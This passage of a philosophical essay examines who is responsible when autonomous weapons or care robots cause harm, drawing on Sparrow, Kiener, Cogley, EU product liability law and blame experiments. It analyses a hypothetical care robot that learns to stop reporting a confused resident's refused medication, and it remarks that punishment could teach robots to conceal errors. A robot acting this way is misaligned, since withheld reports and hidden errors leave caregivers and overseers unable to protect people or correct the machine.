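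Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, replies that blame requires fault. If the commander did nothing wrong, promising to accept blame doesn't make it fitting, just as people don't become hateful by declaring that they deserve hatred. A commander who did something wrong deserves blame with or without the promise.

The law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault, under what is called strict liability. Kiener argues that this is a poor model for war crimes. Strict liability mostly applies to minor offences that carry little stigma, and it usually places the burden on whoever profits most from the danger. Killing prisoners is a serious crime that carries stigma, and a commander doesn't profit from the weapon the way a factory owner profits from a hazardous process.

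Kiener thinks that people can take on a duty to answer for the harm, which is less than accepting blame. They would have to explain and justify what they did, and they could accept this duty before or after the harm. He admits that this may close only part of the responsibility gap.

On this view, the typed name in Arkin's program cannot make an innocent operator guilty, but it identifies someone who owes an explanation and is evidence of what the operator knew. Someone who accepted the order "Enemy convoys must be engaged" can't later claim they had no idea the robot might attack a convoy, and if the order was plainly reckless, they were wrong to accept it.

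The signature is much weaker evidence against the operator when the failure involves something the screens left out. If civilians died because the damage estimator used a faulty model of the blast, the operator could not have found the fault by reading a list of obligations. Using the signature against them would shift blame away from the people who could have corrected the model. The signature is also weak evidence against an operator who had no real chance to refuse the mission, and probably against one who clicks through dozens of similar screens every day.

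### Keeping people in control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that engineers should design machines to remain under "meaningful human control", which they define by two conditions. The machine's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts their own moral responsibility for its effects. Himmelreich observes that this account is more demanding of the machine and less demanding of the commander than his own.

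A moral module is a direct attempt to meet the first condition. The ethical governor makes an aircraft respond to the presence of a hospital, and the consequence engine makes a robot respond when a person is in danger. Neither module ensures that anyone understands the whole system. In the flat, the care worker knows what the heart tablet is for but may never have heard of a ranking of reasons, and the engineer who wrote the ranking program has never met the woman.

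Another way to keep control is to have a person approve every attack. Sparrow agrees that this would avoid the problem in the short to medium term but doubts that it would last, since combat is getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link. Approval may also give a person less control than it appears to. For example, a fighter pilot who fires at an icon that a computer has marked as hostile depends on the computer being right.

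Some recent legal writing starts from such mixed cases. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that accountability gaps for autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those for human soldiers. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that many armed forces intend to use people and AI together, so comparing one against the other is the wrong approach. It calls for a new approach to accountability that doesn't treat gaps as inevitable.

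Governments have not agreed on how much human control is enough. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The main UN talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, work by consensus, so a few reluctant states can block a treaty. Their expert group had to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the convention's 2026 review conference. *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?* quotes Britain's position that existing humanitarian law covers autonomy in weapons and leaves no gap.

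### No gap, or too many people to ask

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology opens a gap at all, and regards responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of machine. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a short argument:

1. An autonomous weapon either is a genuine decision-maker or it isn't.
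2. If it is, then it bears responsibility for its own decisions.
3. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who designed, built and used it, as in any other group project.
4. Either way, there is no gap.

Sparrow's paper contains an answer to this, based on a comparison with child soldiers. They can make their own decisions, so their commanders don't fully control them, but they are too young to be fully responsible for what they do. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to fall into the same intermediate category, which Robillard's first premise leaves out. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't clearly favour Sparrow, because when child soldiers kill civilians, most people blame the adults who armed them, both for the recruitment and for the killings.

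Robillard accepts that there are genuine accidents for which nobody is responsible, with or without robots, but worries that talk of a responsibility gap encourages designers to feel that they are not responsible. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, similarly fears that people, including commanders, may use AI as a pretext for giving up their own judgement, and considers this a more pressing danger than machines acquiring moral standing.

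Kiener (2025) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is too much responsibility rather than a gap. He starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if the driver shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they took every reasonable care.

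He applies this to a self-driving car. Carol's software speeds up when the sensors detect a clear road, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for one. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an explanation, and so do the testers, regulators and designers who contributed. Having made only a small contribution may weaken this duty but doesn't remove it, and neither does the involvement of others.

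In practice, people will still blame each other. A victim owed explanations by a dozen people may find it harder to get one than if there had been a single driver, and Kiener agrees that the real difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people. An explanation also wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, whose argument requires someone a court could justly punish.

People disagree about whether it matters when no one is to blame for a failure. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of this dispute to a long-standing disagreement about what part reactions such as resentment should play in a theory of responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, partly because a machine can relieve people of tragic choices. This argument has some appeal when every option is terrible and none is clearly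 right, but much less when a robot hurts someone because of a badly ranked rule that an engineer could have corrected.

### The ethical black box

Because many people are involved, investigators need a reliable account of what the robot did. In 2017, Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant parts of the robot's internal state so that investigators could establish why the robot acted as it did. A draft standard for these recorders in social robots followed in 2022, covering sensor data, movements and control decisions.

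The humanoid that Bremner and colleagues built had a simple recorder of this kind. It showed that a laboratory robot can keep such a record, but not that strangers could use one to explain an accident. To study whether they could, Winfield, Jirotka and their co-workers planned to stage accidents with volunteers playing victims, witnesses and investigators. In one scenario, an elderly woman collapses at home and her care robot wanders about instead of calling for help.

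A recorder inside the robot might show that one rule outranked another on the day of the accident, but not who decided that a correction could change the ranking, or who approved the change. Arkin's advisor records human decisions, including acceptances and overrides, and an investigator would want both records. The robot's own record is less useful if the robot runs on a neural network, which has no readable rules to store.

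### Compensation without blame

An injured person may need compensation more urgently than someone to blame. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive instead makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

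Under the directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from software still under their control, including updates, so they can't rely on it merely because a robot learned the harmful behaviour after sale.

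One remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the technology makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, so a recorder's data would be valuable.

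The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data. If a robot reported a competent woman's every refusal, she probably couldn't claim compensation under the directive, because losing some privacy and independence isn't on the list. National law still governs claims based on carelessness. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but AIhub reports that it has been completely withdrawn.

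### A care robot that learned not to report

Suppose the robot in the flat has a rule to report to the care worker after two missed doses of the heart tablet. One Monday it reports the woman, and the care worker phones her while she is having lunch with friends. Annoyed, she tells the robot it shouldn't have reported her, because she had said she felt fine. The robot, which learns by the method of Baum and colleagues, adds the rule "if she says she feels fine, do not report" and ranks it above the reporting rule.

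Two months later, an infection leaves the woman confused. She refuses her tablet for five days, telling the robot each time that she feels fine. The robot logs every refusal but reports none. On the sixth day she has a stroke, which her doctors attribute to the missed tablets.

| Party | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | That she disliked the phone call, but not how broadly the robot would apply her complaint | What she said to the robot |
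| The care worker | That the reports had stopped, but not why | Whether to visit or read the robot's log |
| The care provider | That residents could correct the robot, and that a notice of the new rule had arrived | Who reviewed new rules, and how carefully |
| The manufacturer | That one correction could outrank any rule the robot had just acted on | The learning method, the protected rules and the warnings |

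The manufacturer probably deserves most of the blame. The gap argument seems to apply because nobody foresaw this particular chain of events, but the manufacturer could have foreseen the general problem. Sick people often say that they feel fine, and a test with one simulated resident who always said so would have exposed the fault. The manufacturer could also have protected the rule about missed doses from such corrections. It controlled the risk in Himmelreich's sense and had the means to discover it.

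The provider's share of the blame depends on the wording of the notice. If it read "The robot will no longer report missed heart tablets when this resident says she feels fine", a careful reviewer should have rejected the rule. If the clerk who accepted it had 60 notices to approve before lunch, the managers who arranged the work that way are more at fault than the clerk, even if the clerk signed the form. If the notice read only "Preferences updated", most of the blame would return to the manufacturer.

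The care worker took the silence to mean that all was well, as the robot's design had led her to do. She owes the family an explanation, but she was at fault only if she had some reason to check the log and the time to do it. The woman did nothing wrong. She complained about an embarrassing phone call, and the robot turned her complaint into a rule that applied even when her life was at risk. If she had understood the danger, had a clear mind throughout and still wanted no reports, the robot would have been respecting her choice, and there might be nothing to blame anyone for.

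An investigator reconstructing all this would need the original correction, the rule the robot made from it, the notice, the name of whoever accepted it, and the five decisions not to report. If the robot had stored the lesson in a neural network, nobody at the provider could have read it. The provider would then bear less of the blame and the manufacturer more, because only the manufacturer could have tested what the network had learned.

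Under the new directive, the woman could claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The manufacturer might reply that she refused the tablets herself. A court can reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, but a refusal caused by confusion is hardly a fault, and part of the robot's job was to detect such refusals.

The case is harder if everybody took proper care. The manufacturer protected the important rules and tested the robot on thousands of simulated residents, and the provider reviewed each change, but the robot still failed through a combination of factors that no reasonable test would have found. Matthias would call this a responsibility gap, and Robillard would call it an accident. On Kiener's account, the manufacturer and the provider would still have to explain themselves to the resident's family, though nobody would deserve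 punishment.

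## Whether the robot itself can be blamed or punished

The table of parties involved in the woman's stroke left out the robot that stopped reporting her refusals, and most philosophers would leave it out too. They usually argue that a robot is not conscious, cannot suffer, did not choose its values and does not act for moral reasons. On this view, a robot can cause harm, as a falling roof tile can, but it is not a moral agent, meaning something that can be responsible for what it does.

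### Why most philosophers say no

The argument that a robot doesn't choose its values is weak by itself, because people don't choose their upbringing either, and others still hold them responsible as adults. One difference is that an engineer can set a robot's values in an afternoon and reset them the next day.

Whether responsibility requires consciousness is more disputed. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and that none of this requires felt experience. For example, someone who packs a passport for Zurich is using the belief that Switzerland is a country, though holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. A conscious person can therefore have beliefs without feeling them, but a critic could reply that these count as beliefs only because the person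 is conscious. Semler argues that a machine could be a moral agent without consciousness, but does not claim that existing AI systems have moral concepts.

*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* summarises and disputes an argument by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. They argue that using autonomous weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as people do, because the weapons cannot act for the right reasons. They compare the weapon to two soldiers who obey the laws of war, a racist who welcomes the chance to kill and a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. Many people would object to an army that knowingly sent either soldier to fight. The philosophers accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh their objection.

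*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. It argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is better than a soldier who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. This answers the comparison with the racist, since a machine has no hatred to act on, but not the one with the sociopath. If Purves and his co-authors are right, blaming the weapon also makes little sense, because it could not have responded to the reasons it ignored. Baum and colleagues' robot at the bridge acts for reasons only in a limited sense, because nothing in its program represents why drowning is bad.

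St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, make a similar point about caring in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*. They imagine a man called John who acts freely and knows right from wrong but can't care about anything. People would worry about him even if he had always behaved well. Punishment might change what he does, but he would be indifferent to it, and the researchers think the same is true of today's robots. They would trace responsibility to people instead. In their example, a driverless truck in a military convoy hits a man who steps into the road. If the truck failed to detect him in ordinary conditions, the people who set up the operation are accountable, and so are the designers if they never told the commander about the limits of the truck's sensors. If a sudden dust storm hid him, the question of accountability doesn't arise.

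John is not a very convincing example, because many people would blame him more for knowingly hurting someone if he didn't care. St Amant and colleagues are also inconsistent. Their argument depends on distinguishing amoral agents from moral agents, but they count amoral agents as moral agents in a footnote.

### Cogley's argument for punishing robots

In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher Zac Cogley defends the opposite view about a kind of robot that nobody has built. The argument runs roughly as follows:

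1. Robots that are useful in war and other social settings will sometimes act wrongly, and they must learn from it.
2. They therefore need an internal state that human criticism can trigger and that makes them revise their representations.
3. Engineers will eventually be able to build such robots.
4. Anyone who can act wrongly, admit it and change in response to blame deserves blame for acting wrongly.
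5. Such robots would therefore deserve blame, within the field they were trained for.
6. The good reasons for punishing people include deterring others, restoring trust, expressing condemnation and teaching the offender.
7. Punishing these robots would achieve the same things.
8. If it is reasonable to punish people, it is therefore reasonable to punish these robots.

Cogley calls the state in step 2 "machine guilt". It represents that the robot did wrong and how serious it was, and it causes the robot to change how it represents its options. It need not feel unpleasant. Cogley imagines that Sparrow's aircraft bombed the surrendering soldiers because other enemy troops had recently faked a surrender and then attacked. After criticism, machine guilt might lead the aircraft to stop treating a white flag as a probable trick. Cogley cites Arkin's guilt variable as a rudimentary version, although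 that variable only takes away the robot's weapons.

Step 1 is hard to deny, but step 2 goes beyond what correcting errors requires. The robot at the bridge learned to put rescue first without measuring how badly it had behaved, and an engineer can correct a map without blaming anything. Cogley's best support for step 2 is that human behaviour is too varied for fixed rules, and that blame is one way people learn what they got wrong in a new situation.

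For step 3, Cogley cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and a proposal to train driverless cars on recorded crashes that people have scored morally. Neither example involves responding to blame. Language models can now take criticism in ordinary words and apologise, so responding to blame no longer looks remote. But an apology doesn't show that the model will act differently next time.

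Most of the disagreement is about step 4. Cogley holds that blame has functions, such as marking an action as wrong and getting the wrongdoer to admit it, and that someone deserves blame when it can serve those functions. The first function assumes that the robot did wrong rather than merely causing harm, which St Amant and colleagues deny. The second may be too easy to satisfy. If a parking barrier came down on a car, displayed "I was wrong to do that" and adjusted its timer, hardly anyone would think it deserved blame. Cogley could answer that the barrier makes no moral distinctions, but then the argument depends on how much a robot has to understand about morality, which machine guilt doesn't determine.

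The conclusion applies only to machines far more capable than the prototypes described so far. For current weapons and their near successors, Cogley agrees with Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that it is enough to ask whether they put civilians at less risk than all-human armies would, and whether that risk is as low as is technologically feasible.

### Retraining instead of punishing

Engineers who want a robot to behave better can retrain it. Nobody can edit a human offender this way, which is part of why societies rely on punishment. At the end of his essay, Cogley asks why a robot shouldn't simply revise itself as soon as it is told it did wrong. He accepts that this might work just as well, and says the choice depends on how closely people want to copy the way they punish each other. This is a large concession, because there is little reason to punish a robot if a simpler method gets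 the same result.

Two of the four aims in step 6, teaching other robots and teaching the offender, give little reason to punish a robot once retraining is available. Other robots will learn from the punishment only if engineers designed them to, and the engineers could give them the same lesson directly. Punishing the offender to teach it is only another way of retraining it.

Restoring trust and expressing condemnation differ from the other aims of punishment because they concern the people watching. Cogley believes that punishing a robot that deserves it would help meet Sparrow's demand that someone answer for each death. But the dead soldiers' families might see destroying the aircraft as a way to evade responsibility, especially if the officers who sent it kept their posts.

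Punishment could also teach a robot to hide its errors. If people penalize a learning robot whenever they discover an error, it can avoid the penalty by making fewer errors or by concealing them. A designer would have to make honest reports of failure worthwhile for the robot, which is difficult if each report leads to punishment.

### Punishment without suffering

Sparrow argues that a robot that cannot suffer cannot be punished. If engineers built one whose suffering mattered morally, sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using robots to spare soldiers, because the robot's own suffering would then be at stake. Cogley accepts that punishment must by definition harm, so he uses "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. He argues that people may need the pain of guilt to learn, whereas a robot could learn without it, so punishing* robots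 would bring the benefits of punishment with fewer moral drawbacks. If people object only because they enjoy seeing wrongdoers in pain, he thinks that counts against their desire, not against punishing* robots.

This overlooks a third possibility, retributivism, which holds that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not anybody enjoys it or benefits from it. A retributivist can consistently punish people and see no point in punishing* a machine that feels nothing. Cogley concludes that if we have no reason to punish* robots, we should doubt our reasons for punishing people, but this doesn't follow for a retributivist. He mentions serious doubts about retributivism, and his argument works only if those doubts are correct.

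### Copies, updates and erased memories

Punishing a robot also requires identifying the right one. St Amant and colleagues imagine finding a robot that has reportedly done something bad and being told that it is an exact copy of the robot in question, that it now runs a newer version of the software, or that it consists of "this platform plus the Internet".

They compare the copies to drivers who all roll through the same stop sign, one of whom eventually injures a child. The others were just as negligent, but it seems unreasonable to blame them for the injury. Engineers who update every copy of a faulty robot are responding to what the other copies would have done. This is sensible maintenance, but as punishment it would fall on robots that had harmed nobody. Punishing only the robot that caused the harm would not fix the others. If 1,000 care robots had learned not to report refusals and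 one resident had a stroke, disabling her robot would leave the other 999 with the same fault.

Punishing a new version of a robot raises a different problem, because if engineers have already deleted the bad rule, the robot would no longer do what people are punishing it for. Human offenders reform too, but they usually remember the crime and committed it earlier in the same continuous life. A networked robot may also lack clear boundaries, because it can share its search engine, stored knowledge and decision-making programs with many other robots.

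St Amant and colleagues add that robots can receive false memories. Suppose someone erased the record of the bombing from Sparrow's aircraft and copied it into another that had never left its hangar. If machine guilt depended on stored records, the innocent aircraft would admit fault and the guilty one would not. If the air force destroyed an aircraft as punishment but could restore its software from the previous day's backup, it is hard to say what the punishment would have taken away. Retraining avoids most of these puzzles because engineers can apply it to every copy without deciding which one is guilty.

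The public may not draw such fine distinctions. According to *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people judge all AIs for the actions of one.

### Whether to build artificial moral agents

Whether or not robots could deserve punishment, the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins oppose the commercial development of robots with moral reasoning capabilities, which they call artificial moral agents. Supporters say such machines would prevent harm, earn public trust, prevent immoral use, reason better than people do and teach us about human morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins found these reasons inadequate and argued that commercial development should stop until supporters produce better ones.

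Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied that, on balance, there are strong reasons to continue developing such machines responsibly. Instead of the general question, they would ask narrower ones about which kind of machine is appropriate, in what setting and for what purpose.

The narrower questions seem more useful. A robot arm that stops when someone comes near needs a sensor and a stopping rule, and calling it a moral agent adds nothing to ordinary safety engineering. The medicine robot is different because neither reporting a refusal nor logging it is simply the safe choice. Its designers will build in some answer to this conflict even if they never call it ethics. They could also leave the decision to a person, an option that people who argue for moral machines sometimes neglect. Cogley thinks that where fighting justly depends on moral distinctions, it would be wrong to use robots that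 cannot recognise moral considerations and learn from blame. One can accept this and conclude that armies should keep robots out of those situations.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Many people are willing to blame a robot. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a runaway train that would kill four coal miners unless a repairman, or an advanced repair robot, switched it onto a side track where it would kill one. They blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, and more strongly expected it to make the sacrifice.

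The finding about blame has held up better than the one about expectations. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed the first of those experiments and found that 73.5 per cent of participants would permit the robot to switch the train, compared with 65.4 per cent for the human, a difference that chance could easily explain. They then ran two new experiments. The first used the same story with 503 people in Japan. The second used Japanese and American participants and a grimmer story, in which saving the four means opening a chute and dropping a worker to his death. Participants rated blame on a slider from none to the most possible:

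| Story and decision | Average blame for the human | Average blame for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Switch: sacrifices one | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| Switch: does nothing | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Chute: sacrifices one | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Chute: does nothing | 14.3 | 23.7 |

In both stories, people blamed the robot and the human about equally for the sacrifice, but blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. The pattern was similar in the two countries, although the American sample in the second experiment was too small to confirm it on its own. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to imagine and excuse a human's reasons for doing nothing than a robot's.

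These averages leave out participants who rejected the idea of judging a robot, for instance because it only follows its programmers. In the second experiment, they were 151 of the 703 people who read about a robot (about 21 per cent). If they had made up the same share of participants for each decision and had all chosen zero blame, the robot's average would have fallen to about 19 for doing nothing, still above the human's, and to about 33 for the sacrifice, well below the human's. The claim that people blame robots and humans equally for the sacrifice therefore holds only for people willing to blame robots at all.

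Results differ with other stories. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes a first experiment by Yuyan Zhang and co-workers in which people blamed an AI agent more than a human, whichever choice it made. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible for a crash than a human driver, and another in which people judged a crash more harshly when the car was driving itself.

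People also blame robots they have met. Cogley cites an experiment by Peter Kahn and co-workers in which a robot called Robovie judged a game where players had to find seven items. Everyone found more than seven, but Robovie insisted they had found only five. Afterwards, 65 per cent of the players held Robovie accountable to some degree, while none held a vending machine accountable. The experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, but 71 per cent of the players believed it was operating by itself.

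Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's example on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. A general sends a human or AI pilot to bomb a factory, and the pilot kills surrendering soldiers instead. On average, participants rated the AI's moral responsibility above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, but well below the human pilot's. They held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The average rating for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions, so participants seem to have shifted some of the pilot's responsibility to the general. Participants read that the AI was "fully capable of taking its own decisions", which probably encouraged them to blame it.

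Kneer and Christen warn that manufacturers and users could exploit this willingness by steering blame towards the machine. At one point they suggest that people partly excuse a commander who works with an AI, but their results show the opposite. The warning could still apply outside the experiment, where the commander would have lawyers and a press office to help shift the blame. A care company whose robot apologised to the woman's family might also face fewer questions about who let a single complaint outrank the rule on missed doses.
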